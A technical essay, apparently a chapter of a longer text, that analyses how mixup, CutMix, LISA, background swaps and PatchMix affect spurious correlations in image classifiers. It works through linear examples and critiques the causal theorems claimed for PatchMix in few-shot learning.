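The solution is $w$ = 0.26 and $s$ = 0.59. If a positive score means "dog", this predictor classifies 99.9% of the usual pairings correctly but only 11.1% of the unusual ones (dogs on water and boats on grass). Its accuracy on new data with the training proportions is 91.1%. A predictor that uses only the object is 84.1% accurate on every pairing, so someone choosing between the two by accuracy on an ordinary held-out test would pick the one that uses the shortcut.

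### Mixup and the linear shortcut

The simplest way to combine two images is to average them pixel by pixel. *mixup* (2017) averages the labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. At $\lambda$ = 0.7, mixing a dog image with a boat image gives a faint double exposure labelled "70% dog, 30% boat".

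Let $\Sigma_{xx}$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\Sigma_{xy}$ their covariance with the label. If the method draws the two images independently, the cross terms vanish, and for a given $\lambda$

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde{x},\tilde{x}) = (\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2)\,\Sigma_{xx}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}) = (\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2)\,\Sigma_{xy}$$

The averages of inputs and labels do not depend on $\lambda$, so over many pairs the factor simply becomes its own average, $\kappa$. If $\lambda$ is uniform between 0 and 1, $\kappa$ is 2/3. The least-squares weights after mixing are then

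$$\tilde{\beta} = (\kappa\,\Sigma_{xx})^{-1}\,\kappa\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\Sigma_{xy} = \beta$$

Both covariances shrink by the same factor, which cancels, so the predictor keeps its weights of 0.26 and 0.59 and still gets 11.1% of the unusual pairings right.

This is because in 81% of the dog and boat pairs that mixup combines, the dog is on grass and the boat is on water. In these blends, the proportion of grass equals the proportion of "dog" in the label, so the context predicts the mixed label perfectly.

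This result covers only linear least squares. A penalty on large weights would break the equality, because shrinking the covariances by $\kappa$ has the same effect as making the penalty $1/\kappa$ times as strong. The cancellation also does not carry over to cross-entropy, the loss on predicted probabilities that classifiers normally use in training. With the same two coordinates and no mixing, cross-entropy gives weights of 2 and 2.2, and the classifier gets 46% of the unusual pairings right. In a deep network, the features of a blended image are generally not the blend of the two images' features.

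*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) studies functions that, unlike linear models, can take almost any shape. It derives the best classifier for the mixup loss in closed form and constructs a dataset on which that classifier fails to minimise the ordinary training loss. Under mild conditions on the data, the classifier does minimise it. But we can learn little from this about whether the classifier relies on shortcuts, because several rules can fit the same labels.

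For deep networks, the question therefore has to be settled by experiment. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested mixup on four datasets in which the class is known to be spuriously correlated with a context. Colored MNIST has handwritten digits in two classes, and the context is their colour, red or green. Waterbirds has water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds. In their version of CelebA, the classes are men and women and the context is hair colour. CivilComments has toxic and harmless online comments, and the context is the demographic group mentioned. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the combination of class and context where it does worst.

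Compared with ordinary training, mixup raised worst-group accuracy by 3.1 points on Colored MNIST but lowered it by 7.5 on Waterbirds and 1.4 on CelebA. These image results agree fairly well with the linear calculation. On CivilComments, however, mixup raised worst-group accuracy by 11.2 points, so it can help against a spurious correlation in at least some cases.

### CutMix and the area-weighted label

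*CutMix* (2019) pastes a rectangle from one image into another instead of blending them. The procedure draws $\lambda$ at random, places a box covering a share $1-\lambda$ of the picture at a random position, and fills it with the pixels from the same position in the donor image, the one that supplies the inserted content. With a mask $M$ that is 1 outside the box and 0 inside it,

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_i + (1-M) \odot x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

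where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A box half as wide and half as high as the picture covers a quarter of it, so a dog photograph with such a box from a boat photograph gets the label "75% dog, 25% boat".

The label depends on the area of the box, not on its content. If the box contains only water, the label still includes 25% "boat". The network can predict that 25% only from the water, so the example trains it to treat water as a sign of boats. In the same way, if the box covers the dog, the example trains the network to predict 75% "dog" from the remaining grass.

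In an extreme case, mixing images can create a shortcut that was not there before. Suppose objects are tiny, appear at random positions and are always recognisable when visible. The object coordinate adds +1 for a visible dog and −1 for a visible boat. The context coordinate is the share of the picture covered by grass minus the share covered by water. Without mixing, the object determines the label exactly, and least squares gives it a weight of 1 and the context a weight of 0.

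Now let every training image have a quarter-sized box from a random donor. The original object survives with probability 3/4 and the donor's object appears with probability 1/4. The object coordinate still has a variance of 1, but its covariance with the label is (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625. The context coordinate has a variance of 0.625 and a covariance of 0.5 with both the label and the object coordinate. Solving

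$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.625 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} w \\ s \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.625 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives a weight of 0.375 on the object and 0.5 on the context. An ordinary, unmixed dog on water then scores 0.375 − 0.5 = −0.125, and the predictor calls it a boat.

The effect arises because context covers the whole picture, so its visible area follows the label closely, while a small object is either inside the box or outside it. If the object filled the frame evenly, its visible area would equal its share of the label, and the weights would stay at 1 and 0. Photographs fall between these extremes. PatchMix instead labels regions of the mixed image separately.

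The results on ordinary benchmarks are much more favourable. *CutMix* reports gains of 2.28 and 1.70 percentage points on ImageNet for two sizes of network. It also reports a substantial improvement in weakly supervised localisation, in which a network trained only on class labels must locate the object. This is some evidence that networks trained with CutMix use more of the object, perhaps because the box often hides its most recognisable part. But a network can locate a dog and still rely partly on the grass to classify it, and localisation on ordinary photographs does not test whether the network would still recognise the dog against water.

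### Choosing which images to mix

Random pairing preserves the correlation because most random pairs contain no information that separates object from context. In the example, 9% of random pairs show the same class in different contexts, and another 9% show different classes in the same context. LISA, the method of Yao and colleagues, uses only these two kinds of pair. It mixes them with mixup's formula, and cross-validation determines how often it uses each kind.

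When LISA mixes a dog on grass with a dog on water, the label remains "dog" whatever $\lambda$ is. The context coordinate becomes $\lambda b - (1-\lambda)b = (2\lambda-1)b$, where $b$ is the context of the image with share $\lambda$. When it mixes a dog and a boat that are both on grass, the context stays at $b$ and the label becomes $(2\lambda-1)y$. Both kinds of pair give

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde{b},\tilde{y}) = 0.8 \cdot E[2\lambda - 1]$$

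This is zero if $\lambda$ averages one half. The covariance between context and object coordinate is then also zero, so the least-squares predictor gives the context no weight. LISA draws $\lambda$ from a Beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and need not average one half. If the average were 0.6, a covariance of 0.16 would remain.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. Upweighting makes images from small groups count for more during training, and Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group directly.

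| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| Mixup | 3.1 | 56.2 | 46.4 | 67.2 |
| Upweighting | 66.0 | 88.0 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
| Mixup and upweighting | 71.8 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 66.1 |
| Group DRO | 68.6 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
| LISA | 73.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 |

LISA was best on three of the four datasets and slightly behind Group DRO on Waterbirds. There, it raised worst-group accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 91.8%. Average accuracy is likely to drop when a model stops using a cue that is usually right.

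Much of LISA's advantage over ordinary training probably comes from using rare images more often. Suppose the training set has 900 dogs on grass and 100 on water. If every dog needs a partner from the other context, each dog on water serves as a partner nine times on average, and dogs on water make up half the content of the mixed images. Upweighting rare images achieves a similar balance without mixing. On Waterbirds, upweighting alone gained 24.3 of the 25.5 points that LISA gained over ordinary training. LISA's lead over mixup and upweighting combined is the best estimate of what selective pairing itself contributes. That lead was 1.5 points on Colored MNIST, 3.6 on Waterbirds, 1.3 on CelebA and 6.5 on CivilComments.

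Yao and colleagues also tested directly whether the models' outputs depended less on context. They trained a simple classifier to guess the context from each model's raw class scores. On Colored MNIST it was right 83% of the time after ordinary training, 92% after mixup and 58% after LISA. On Waterbirds the figures were much closer, at 95%, 94% and 90%. The levels are hard to interpret because class and context may be correlated in the data used for this test. In the dogs-and-boats data, knowing that a picture shows a dog is enough to guess "grass" with 90% accuracy, so the classifier would be right fairly often even if the model used only the object. The comparison between methods is more informative, and LISA had the lowest figure on all four datasets they tested this way.

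The theory for LISA covers a linear classifier fitted by least squares to data from two classes and two contexts. The data for each combination of class and context follow a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix, and the average difference between the classes is the same in both contexts. Under these assumptions, LISA provably has a lower worst-group error than ordinary training or mixup if the spurious correlation is strong enough and there are many more images than features. The result depends heavily on the class difference being the same in both contexts, because this guarantees that an invariant rule exists.

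LISA also beat ordinary training on five datasets with new domains at test time, such as images from a new hospital. Average accuracy on the hospital dataset, Camelyon17, rose from 70.3% to 77.1%, though repeated runs of LISA varied by about 6.5 points. But on three of the five datasets, Yao and colleagues got the best results by mixing images of the same class without regard to domain. In the linear example, this procedure would not make the predictor rely less on context. Mixing dogs with random dogs and boats with random boats reduces the variation within each class but leaves the average gap in context between the classes unchanged, so the correlation rises from 0.80 to 0.85. Both weights grow by about 10%, and the predictor classifies every image as before. The gains on those three datasets therefore need another explanation, such as greater variety in the training images. Yao and colleagues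 measured only a weak association between domain and class in these datasets, so there may have been little spurious correlation to remove.

A related experiment varied the distance between the training and test backgrounds in MetaShift, a collection of everyday photographs. LISA's lead over the best competing method was 1.2 points at the smallest distance, 0.8 and 1.9 at the middle two, and 3.3 at the largest. Plain mixup did better than LISA on datasets without a spurious correlation, so selective pairing helps with spurious correlations but isn't a better augmentation in general.

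The main drawback is that the form of LISA that removes the covariance needs a context label for every training image. These labels are easy to provide when contexts are hospitals but harder when they are photograph backgrounds. LISA also needs counterexamples, because if every dog stood on grass and every boat on water, neither kind of pair would exist. Few-shot learning makes both problems worse, since standard collections such as miniImageNet have no context labels and the support set of a 1-shot task contains only one image per class. Selective pairing could still work during base training if someone labelled the contexts of the base images.

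### Swapping only the context

A label-preserving swap keeps an image's object and label but replaces its context with that of a donor image, and it needs no counterexamples. We assume for now that the swap is perfect, meaning that it removes all of the old context, keeps all of the object and leaves no trace of the donor's object.

If the donors are a random sample of the whole training set, half of them have grass. Let $q$ be the share of images that undergo a swap. The share of dogs on grass becomes

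$$P(\text{grass} \mid \text{dog}) = 0.9(1-q) + 0.5q$$

The share of dogs pictured on grass falls from 90% to 70% when the method swaps half of the images. It falls to 50% when the method swaps all of them, which reduces the correlation between class and context to zero. This would happen even if every dog had originally stood on grass.

But the result depends on which images supply the backgrounds. If dogs take their backgrounds only from boats and boats only from dogs, the 0.5 in the formula becomes 0.1. Swapping half of the images then brings the share of dogs on grass to 50%, but swapping all of them lowers it to 10%. The correlation is then −0.8, as strong as before but in the opposite direction, and a model can learn to predict "boat" from grass.

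The next table gives the results for the least-squares predictor, tested on real, unmixed images. "Original mix" means that 90% of the test images have the usual pairing. The LISA results hold if $\lambda$ averages one half.

| Training images | Correlation of class and context | Accuracy, usual pairing | Accuracy, unusual pairing | Accuracy, original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 99.9% | 11.1% | 91.1% |
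| Mixup with random pairs | 0.8 | 99.9% | 11.1% | 91.1% |
| LISA | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Half swapped, any donor | 0.4 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 90.7% |
| All swapped, any donor | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| All swapped, donors from the other class | −0.8 | 11.1% | 99.9% | 20.0% |

Swapping half of the images raises accuracy on unusual pairings from 11.1% to 70.0% and lowers accuracy on the original mix by only 0.4 points. Removing the correlation altogether lowers accuracy on the original mix by another 6.6 points, because the context is informative as long as the pairing holds. The benefit of the half swap could easily go unnoticed on a standard benchmark, or even appear as a small loss.

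The reversal caused by donors from other classes is most severe with two classes. Suppose there are $N$ equally common classes, each with its own typical context in 90% of its images and the other contexts equally often in the rest. After a complete swap with donors from other classes, an image has its class's typical context with probability $0.1/(N-1)$, compared with $1/N$ if context were independent of class. Each context is then mainly evidence against the class it was typical of. With two classes, guessing the class from the context alone is right 90% of the time. With five classes it is right 24.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and with the 64 training classes of miniImageNet the advantage almost disappears (1.58% compared with 1.56%). The reversal is therefore stronger when the donors come from a small training episode than when they come from the whole base set.

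A perfect swap requires the object's exact boundary, but not the label for each context that LISA requires. The object and its new surroundings must also look natural enough for the resulting picture to be useful for training.

### When augmentation acts as an intervention

A photographer could intervene on the context by tossing a coin to decide where to photograph each dog and boat. An augmentation can imitate this if it leaves the class intact, chooses the change independently of the label, and affects every spurious feature. Random mixup fails the independence condition because it adds equal shares of the other image's context and label. Swaps with donor images from other classes also fail it. Cropping out part of the dog does not leave the class intact, and neither would replacing the background of a bookshop.

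Neglecting the third condition can make some errors worse. For example, if 90% of the dogs are in sunshine and 90% of the boats are under clouds, and light is unrelated to ground within each class, least squares gives weights of 0.18 to the object and 0.40 each to ground and light. The predictor then classifies dogs on grass under clouds correctly 84.1% of the time, because the ground and light cancel out. If augmentation swaps the ground in every image but leaves the light unchanged, the weight on ground drops to zero, but the weight on light rises to 0.59, and accuracy on dogs under clouds is 11.1% whatever they stand on.

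Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, state the idea formally. In their causal graph, the class determines some features of an image, $h_y$, and the domain (the context, in this example) determines others, $h_d$. A hidden confounder links class and domain, and a function $g$ produces the image from both sets of features. An augmentation simulates an intervention on the domain if changing the finished image gives the same result as changing the domain's features before the image existed:

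$$\mathrm{aug}(g(h_d, h_y)) = g(h_d', h_y)$$

$h_y$ is unchanged on the right side of the equation because the augmentation must preserve the class. If the new value $h_d'$ is random and unrelated to the label, the augmented data no longer contain the spurious link. This follows from the graph and the equation, but nobody observes $h_d$ and $h_y$ in a photograph, so researchers must judge whether a particular augmentation satisfies the equation. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that an augmentation may miss some of the domain's features.

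They therefore propose training a classifier for each candidate augmentation to guess the domain from augmented images, then choosing the augmentation that makes this hardest. On Colored MNIST, augmentation raised test accuracy from 17.1% to 74.1%, close to the 75% possible from shape alone, given the random errors built into the labels. Applying every available augmentation at once hurt performance. The method needs domain labels, and it can favour an augmentation that damages the object, since this can also make the domain harder to guess.

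In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) replace the judgment about hidden features with an assumption about the outcome. They assume that the outcome is a function $f$ of the input plus a disturbance, and that a hidden confounder can affect both the input and the disturbance. An augmentation is "outcome invariant" if it never changes the value of $f$. For example, a picture of a cat still shows a cat after a small rotation. They show that training on such augmented data is equivalent to training on data from a soft intervention, which changes how the input is generated without fixing its value.

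They then prove that, for a linear model with normally distributed variables and unlimited data, training with outcome-invariant augmentation estimates $f$ at least as well as training without it. The estimate is strictly better only if the augmentation moves the input along spurious features, meaning those correlated with the disturbance. The dogs-and-boats predictor behaves similarly. Adding random noise of variance 1 to the context coordinate without changing the label reduces the weight on context from 0.59 to 0.24 and raises the weight on the object from 0.26 to 0.40. Noise on an unrelated coordinate would change neither weight.

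From this result, Akbar and colleagues conclude that practitioners should use such augmentations generously, even applying every one available. That advice conflicts with Ilse and colleagues' finding that combining all augmentations was harmful. The likely reason is that the guarantee requires exact invariance, while real augmentations can blur or distort the object. Akbar and colleagues leave approximate invariance to future work. The guarantee also applies only to an average over inputs, so performance can still worsen on particular combinations, such as the dog on grass under clouds.

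In their own experiment on Colored MNIST, small changes in hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position improved accuracy substantially, although they say none of these directly manipulated the colour that served as the shortcut. They interpret the improvement as a result of reduced confounding, but it is less clear here than in their simulations that the augmentation worked by changing the spurious feature. They kept the number of training examples fixed, so a larger dataset cannot explain the improvement.

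A more recent analysis treats the distance between augmented and original data as a cost. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, study the gap between a model's expected loss on the original distribution $D$ and its loss on the augmented training set. Their transformations change an image but not its label. If the loss is sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are rare, and $R$ measures its spread, they prove that

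$$|\text{gap}| \le R\left(\sqrt{2\,D_{KL}(D \,\|\, D')} + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}\,I(S;W)} + A\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the augmented distribution $D'$ has moved from the original. The mutual information $I(S;W)$ measures how much information the trained model $W$ contains about its $m$ training examples $S$, and $A$ reflects the model's sensitivity to the particular transformations drawn. Stronger augmentation tends to reduce the memorisation term, $I(S;W)$, but increases the other two. They conclude that models trained with moderate augmentation should usually generalise best.

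Under this bound, the accuracy gap between the augmented and the original mix can be large when augmentation breaks a spurious correlation. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, $R$ is 1/2. For the dogs and boats, the divergence term alone then allows a gap of 24 percentage points when half of the images undergo a swap with any donor, 43 when all do, and 94 when all take donors from the other class. The least-squares predictor's accuracy differs between the two mixes by about 5, 0 and 71 points. The bound is loosest for the complete swap with any donor, because the divergence reflects the change in backgrounds but not the fact that the predictor has stopped using them.

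Bouyahia and colleagues ask how well a model does when the original pairing still holds, so the context is a useful cue. They note that the divergence term vanishes if the aim is instead to do well on the augmented distribution. If dogs in the test set are as likely to be on water as on grass, the complete swap with random donors produces the right distribution, and the original data are shifted relative to it.

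## PatchMix: the algorithm and its causal argument

CutMix gives each mixed picture a single label weighted by area, even if the pasted box contains only water. PatchMix pastes the same kind of box but gives each region the label of the photograph it came from. Liu, Fu and colleagues introduced PatchMix in 2021 in *Learning a Few-shot Embedding Model with Contrastive Learning*. They hoped that mixing patches from different photographs would disrupt links such as the one between horses and grass in the base classes.

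Xu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first paper, published an extended version in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2023. They built the method around prototypes, added two training modules, and argued from a causal graph that PatchMix identifies causal features while CutMix does not.

### A prediction at every position

ProtoNet reduces each image to a single feature vector. Just before that step, a convolutional network has a feature map, a grid of feature vectors in which each position corresponds to one region of the image. Dense classification keeps the grid and classifies every position separately. Lifchitz, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) brought this idea to few-shot learning in *Dense Classification and Implanting for Few-Shot Learning*. They trained every position, including those over the background, to predict the label of the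 whole image. They justified this by the size of the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given position. On a map as coarse as 5×5, receptive fields are large, so the features at a position over grass can still respond to a dog nearby.

Xu and colleagues combine dense classification with prototypes. The network computes the prototypes $c_n$ as before but leaves the query's feature map whole. It then compares the vector $f_{ij}(x)$ at each position with every prototype:

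$$p_{ij}(n \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f_{ij}(x), c_n))}{\sum_m \exp(\mathrm{sim}(f_{ij}(x), c_m))}$$

where sim is a measure of similarity. In training, each position has its own cross-entropy term, $-\log p_{ij}(Y_{ij} \mid x)$, where $Y_{ij}$ is the label at that position. At test time, the model averages the predictions over the whole map.

This average includes the background. Suppose a dog fills 12 of 36 positions, and the model assigns "dog" a probability of 0.9 at those positions and 0.2 at the other 24. The average is 0.43, so in a two-class task the model misclassifies the image, even though it recognises the dog wherever the dog is visible.

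### The box and the label map

During training, PatchMix changes the query images of each episode and leaves the support images out of the mixing. For each query it works as follows:

1. Pick another query image from the same episode as the donor.
2. Draw $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and make a box with width $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ and height $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, where $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the image.
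3. Place the box at random, entirely inside the picture, and fill it with the donor's pixels from the same place.
4. Scale the box down to the size of the feature map. Positions inside it take the donor's label, and all others keep the query's label.

Suppose that a dog picture of 84×84 pixels receives a box from a boat picture and that $\lambda$ = 0.75. The box measures 42×42 pixels, because $84\sqrt{0.25}$ = 42. On a 6×6 feature map it covers 3×3 positions if it lines up with the grid, so 9 positions get the label "boat" and 27 keep the label "dog". The loss is

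$$L = -\sum_{27\ \text{positions}} \log p_{ij}(\text{dog}) \; - \sum_{9\ \text{positions}} \log p_{ij}(\text{boat})$$

CutMix would label the whole picture "75% dog, 25% boat" without specifying which part is which. The main version of PatchMix uses an 11×11 map, on which the same box is 5.5 positions wide, so some positions along its edge contain pixels from both photographs but get only one label.

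Xu and colleagues say in one place that donors come from different classes, and in another that a donor can be any other query from the episode. Under the second description, about one in five donors in a 5-way episode would have the same class as the image that receives the patch. This inconsistency matters less here than for the swaps in the last section, because each pasted region keeps its own label.

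Because the box must fit inside the picture, it covers the middle far more often than the margins, a side effect that the paper does not discuss. For any $\lambda$ up to 0.75, it covers the exact centre wherever it lands. Over all values of $\lambda$, it covers half of the picture on average but hides the centre point 84% of the time. Photographers usually place their subject near the middle, so in the dog picture the box often hides the dog and leaves the surrounding grass with the label "dog".

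### Reconstruction and similar classes

The first additional module, correlation-guided reconstruction, uses both the dog picture with a piece of the boat picture and the boat picture with the missing piece of the dog picture. Together, these mixed images contain everything in the two originals. The module assigns each position to one of the original photographs by comparing it with positions known to come from each. It then arranges the positions into two complete maps, from which a decoder is trained to redraw the photographs. The loss penalises wrong assignments and differences between the redrawn and original pixels. Xu and colleagues hope this will make features of different classes easier to tell apart.

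This module appears to work against the aim of removing context. A decoder can redraw the grass only if the features retain information about it. Ground, lighting and colour also help identify which photograph a patch came from. Training with this module therefore favours keeping non-causal features, and the causal argument below does not cover the module.

The second module, hardness-aware PatchMix, runs in a second stage of training and chooses donors from similar classes, with the aim of separating classes whose causal features resemble each other, such as dogs and wolves. It uses the first-stage network to compare the prototypes of the classes in an episode, and finds a route through the classes on which neighbours are as similar as possible (a travelling salesman problem). Each class takes its donors from the next class on the route, so a dog picture is more likely to receive a piece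 of a fox than of a boat. An extra loss term keeps the new network's predictions close to those of the first-stage network.

### The causal graph

The graph has five variables: the label $Y$, the causal features $S$, the non-causal features $Z$, the image $I$, and an indicator $C$, which is 1 if the image is in the training set. $S$ and $Z$ together produce the image, and $Y$ and $Z$ together determine whether it enters the training set. The path that matters is

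$$S \leftarrow Y \rightarrow C \leftarrow Z$$

$C$ is a collider, as in the earlier example of dogs in parks and foxes in winter, and all the training images have $C$ = 1, so $Y$ and $Z$ are correlated among them. To address this, PatchMix changes the images, whereas *Interventional Few-Shot Learning* adjusted the classifier.

According to Xu and colleagues, the background adds information about the label even when the causal features are known. We can check this with the earlier dataset of 80 dogs on grass, 20 dogs on snow, 20 foxes on grass and 80 foxes on snow. Suppose half the animals in each group are so blurred that a dog looks exactly like a fox. Of the 50 blurred animals on grass, 40 are dogs, so a model that fits the data perfectly gives a blurred animal an 80% probability of being a dog on grass and a 20% probability on snow. Before selection, both probabilities would have been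 50%. For sharp animals the background adds no information, so the argument applies only where the causal features leave some doubt about the label. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that classifiers can use the background even when the object determines the label completely, but this was caused by the training process, which this graph does not represent.

PatchMix produces three kinds of patch, and Xu and colleagues treat each separately:

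- Some patches come from a single photograph and contain part of the object. They argue that the mixing removes other patches that may hold spurious features, so these patches depend less on context.
- Others lie across the edge of the box and combine causal features from one photograph with non-causal features from another. The pairing is random, so $S$ and $Z$ become independent.
- The remaining patches contain no causal features at all.

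### The two theorems

Theorem 3.1 divides the network into a part $\psi$, which turns the image into a representation, and a part $\theta$, which predicts the label from that representation. Its first main assumption is that the function $f_I$, which produces an image from $S$ and $Z$, is injective. This means that different combinations of causal and non-causal features never produce the same image, so both could in principle be recovered from the image. The second is that the trained model fits the true distribution of labels, $p^*(y \mid I)$, perfectly. Under these assumptions, the theorem states that the representation depends on $Z$ after training on the original data, but that after training with PatchMix such dependence has "Lebesgue measure 0", so it would have probability zero if the parameters were drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

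The proof of the PatchMix half has three steps. First, the network's prediction depends on the image only through $\psi(I)$, so $\psi(I)$ must contain everything the prediction needs. Second, if mixing has made the label independent of $Z$ once $S$ is known, a perfect fit must give the same prediction for any two backgrounds $z_1$ and $z_2$. Writing the representation as a function $h(s,z)$, this means

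$$p_\theta(y \mid h(s,z_1)) = p_\theta(y \mid h(s,z_2)) = p^*(y \mid s)$$

Third, if $h$ still varied with $z$, the classifier $\theta$ would have to cancel that variation exactly. The proof excludes this case as an event of measure zero.

According to a companion theorem, a network trained with CutMix under the same assumptions must learn a representation that depends on $Z$. The reason given is that both photographs determine the area-weighted label, so it stays connected to the non-causal features of both. This fits the earlier calculation, in which CutMix created a shortcut for small objects. But when a box contains only water, PatchMix also trains the network to associate water with boats. It gives nine positions the full label "boat", whereas CutMix adds 25% "boat" to the label of the whole picture.

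Nobody appears to have published a critique of these theorems. The objections that follow are new, and their calculations use idealised data.

### Grass keeps its label

The weak point in the second step of the proof is the patch without an object. In the training set of dogs and boats, 90% of the dogs are on grass and 90% of the boats are on water, so a patch that shows only grass comes from a dog picture 90% of the time. When PatchMix pastes such a patch into another picture, the patch keeps its label, so 90% of grass patches are still labelled "dog". A model that fits this distribution perfectly must give "dog" a probability of 0.9 on a grass patch and 0.1 on a water patch, so its representation must distinguish grass from water. The first half of the theorem uses the same reasoning to show that ordinary training leads to dependence on $Z$.

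The injectivity assumption fails at the same place. The proof needs it to recover $s$ from the image and replace $p^*(y \mid I)$ with $p^*(y \mid s)$. A patch of grass looks the same whether a poodle or a terrier stood next to it, so nobody can recover the dog's features from the patch.

Xu and colleagues did consider patches without causal content. They argue that PatchMix randomly replaces the original non-causal features with others, so that these features no longer correlate with the label. Larger feature maps have more positions that lack the object but still carry its label, and they similarly argue that random content from other classes makes this supervision more robust. Their reasoning would work if PatchMix changed a patch's content but kept its label, but it replaces both together. A patch of grass labelled "dog" may be replaced by a patch of water labelled "boat", which also lacks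 the object its label names.

Shortcuts that fit inside a small patch are common enough to matter. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that classify small patches separately and average the results, ignoring how the patches fit together. Using 33×33-pixel patches from 224×224-pixel images, the networks included the correct class in their top five guesses 87.6% of the time. They often recognised the tench by human fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. If PatchMix pasted a patch showing those fingers into a picture of a boat, the patch would still be labelled "tench".

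Their results also suggest that the problem is limited, since some backgrounds, such as the forest behind a deer, had little effect on the networks' predictions. A forest may be too common among other classes to help identify a deer. Similarly, if ten of miniImageNet's 64 training classes appeared on grass equally often, a patch of grass would give each of them a probability of only 10%.

### What the mixing does break

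PatchMix does weaken the link between the label at one position and the context at another. In the 6×6 example with a 3×3 box, 243 of the 630 pairs of positions (39%) combine two different photographs. If donors are random, the correlation between the label at one position and the ground at another falls from 0.8 to 0.49, averaged over all pairs, but the correlation at the same position stays at 0.8. Neighbouring positions are less affected, because only 6 to 12 of the 60 adjacent pairs lie across the edge of the box.

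The swap is useful at a position that shows the dog. Part of the position's surroundings now comes from another photograph, but its label is still "dog", so the swap trains the network to recognise the dog without relying on what lies across the edge.

For a position that shows only ground, the effect can be harmful. Its receptive field may include an object from another photograph, while its own label still follows the ground. Suppose a position shows water and the only visible object is a dog. Suppose too that object and ground come from different photographs 39% of the time, as for a random pair of positions, and that donors are equally likely to be dogs or boats. The visible object then matches the position's label with probability 0.614 + 0.386/2 = 0.807. Since 10% of dogs and 90% of boats are on water, a perfect fit gives

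$$P(\text{dog}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.807}{0.1 \times 0.807 + 0.9 \times 0.193} \approx 0.32$$

Without mixing, the answer would be 1, because the object and the ground would always come from the same photograph. A network that applied the new rule to an ordinary photograph of a dog on water would score "boat" highest at every ground position. Even if it gave "dog" a probability of 1 wherever the dog was visible, the dog would have to fill at least 10 of the 36 positions for the average to favour "dog".

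This calculation is close to a worst case, because it assumes that the network can't match each object to its ground. Real boxes have sharp edges, and a network that detects them could infer that the dog and the water come from the same photograph. The reconstruction module explicitly trains it to make such distinctions. The network would then need the ground only when the box has hidden the position's own object, but the placement of the box means this happens often.

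How much the useful effect contributes also depends on how networks combine evidence. Brendel and Bethge masked separate parts of images and compared the effect of masking them together with the sum of the effects of masking each one alone. In VGG-16, an older and fairly simple network, they found few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper networks showed more. If a network mostly adds up local evidence, it makes little use of the connections between distant patches, so breaking them should change little.

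### Context that the classifier ignores

Even if mixing did make the label independent of the background, the third step of the proof, from the prediction to the representation, would still be a problem. Let the representation have two coordinates, one for the animal and one equal to $uz$, where $z$ is the ground and $u$ is a parameter of the network. Let the classifier give the second coordinate a weight of $v$. The prediction does not depend on the ground if $uv = 0$. This can happen because the network does not encode the ground ($u = 0$), or because it does but the classifier gives it no weight ($v = 0$).

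The proof rules out the second possibility because it has measure zero. But each possibility is a line in the $(u, v)$ plane, and a line has no area, so the first possibility, which the theorem requires, is just as improbable for random parameters. Trained parameters are not random in any case, since training searches for values that satisfy such conditions.

The theorem avoids this difficulty only if $\psi$ has exactly as many coordinates as there are causal features. Then, if the prediction needs every coordinate, none is left to encode the background. Nobody knows how many causal features photographs have, and real networks have hundreds of features. A linear classifier for 64 base classes responds to at most 63 directions in the feature space. With 512 features, at least 449 directions could carry information about the background without affecting the classifier's predictions.

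Research on ordinary classification shows that networks do retain such information. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that networks learn the relevant features alongside the spurious ones, and that retraining only the final layer can make them much more robust. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that Group DRO's gains come largely from better final-layer weights, with little improvement in how well the network represents the relevant features.

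Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, tested what happens when such a network gets a new classifier, using CelebA portraits with blond hair as the class and gender as the spurious attribute. A network trained with Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. When they froze its features and trained a new final layer on the original, biased data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, close to the 40.0% for ordinary training. A separate classifier recovered gender from the features with 92.5% accuracy, although, as Deng and colleagues point out, this does not mean that the original classifier used gender. The results show that a new classifier can easily learn the shortcut from the same features that a robust classifier uses.

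Few-shot testing always replaces the classifier because the novel classes need new prototypes, and these prototypes cannot learn to discount the ground. In the first example, a base classifier with no weight on the ground would have classified the dog on snow correctly, using the same two coordinates that gave "fox" when compared with the prototypes.

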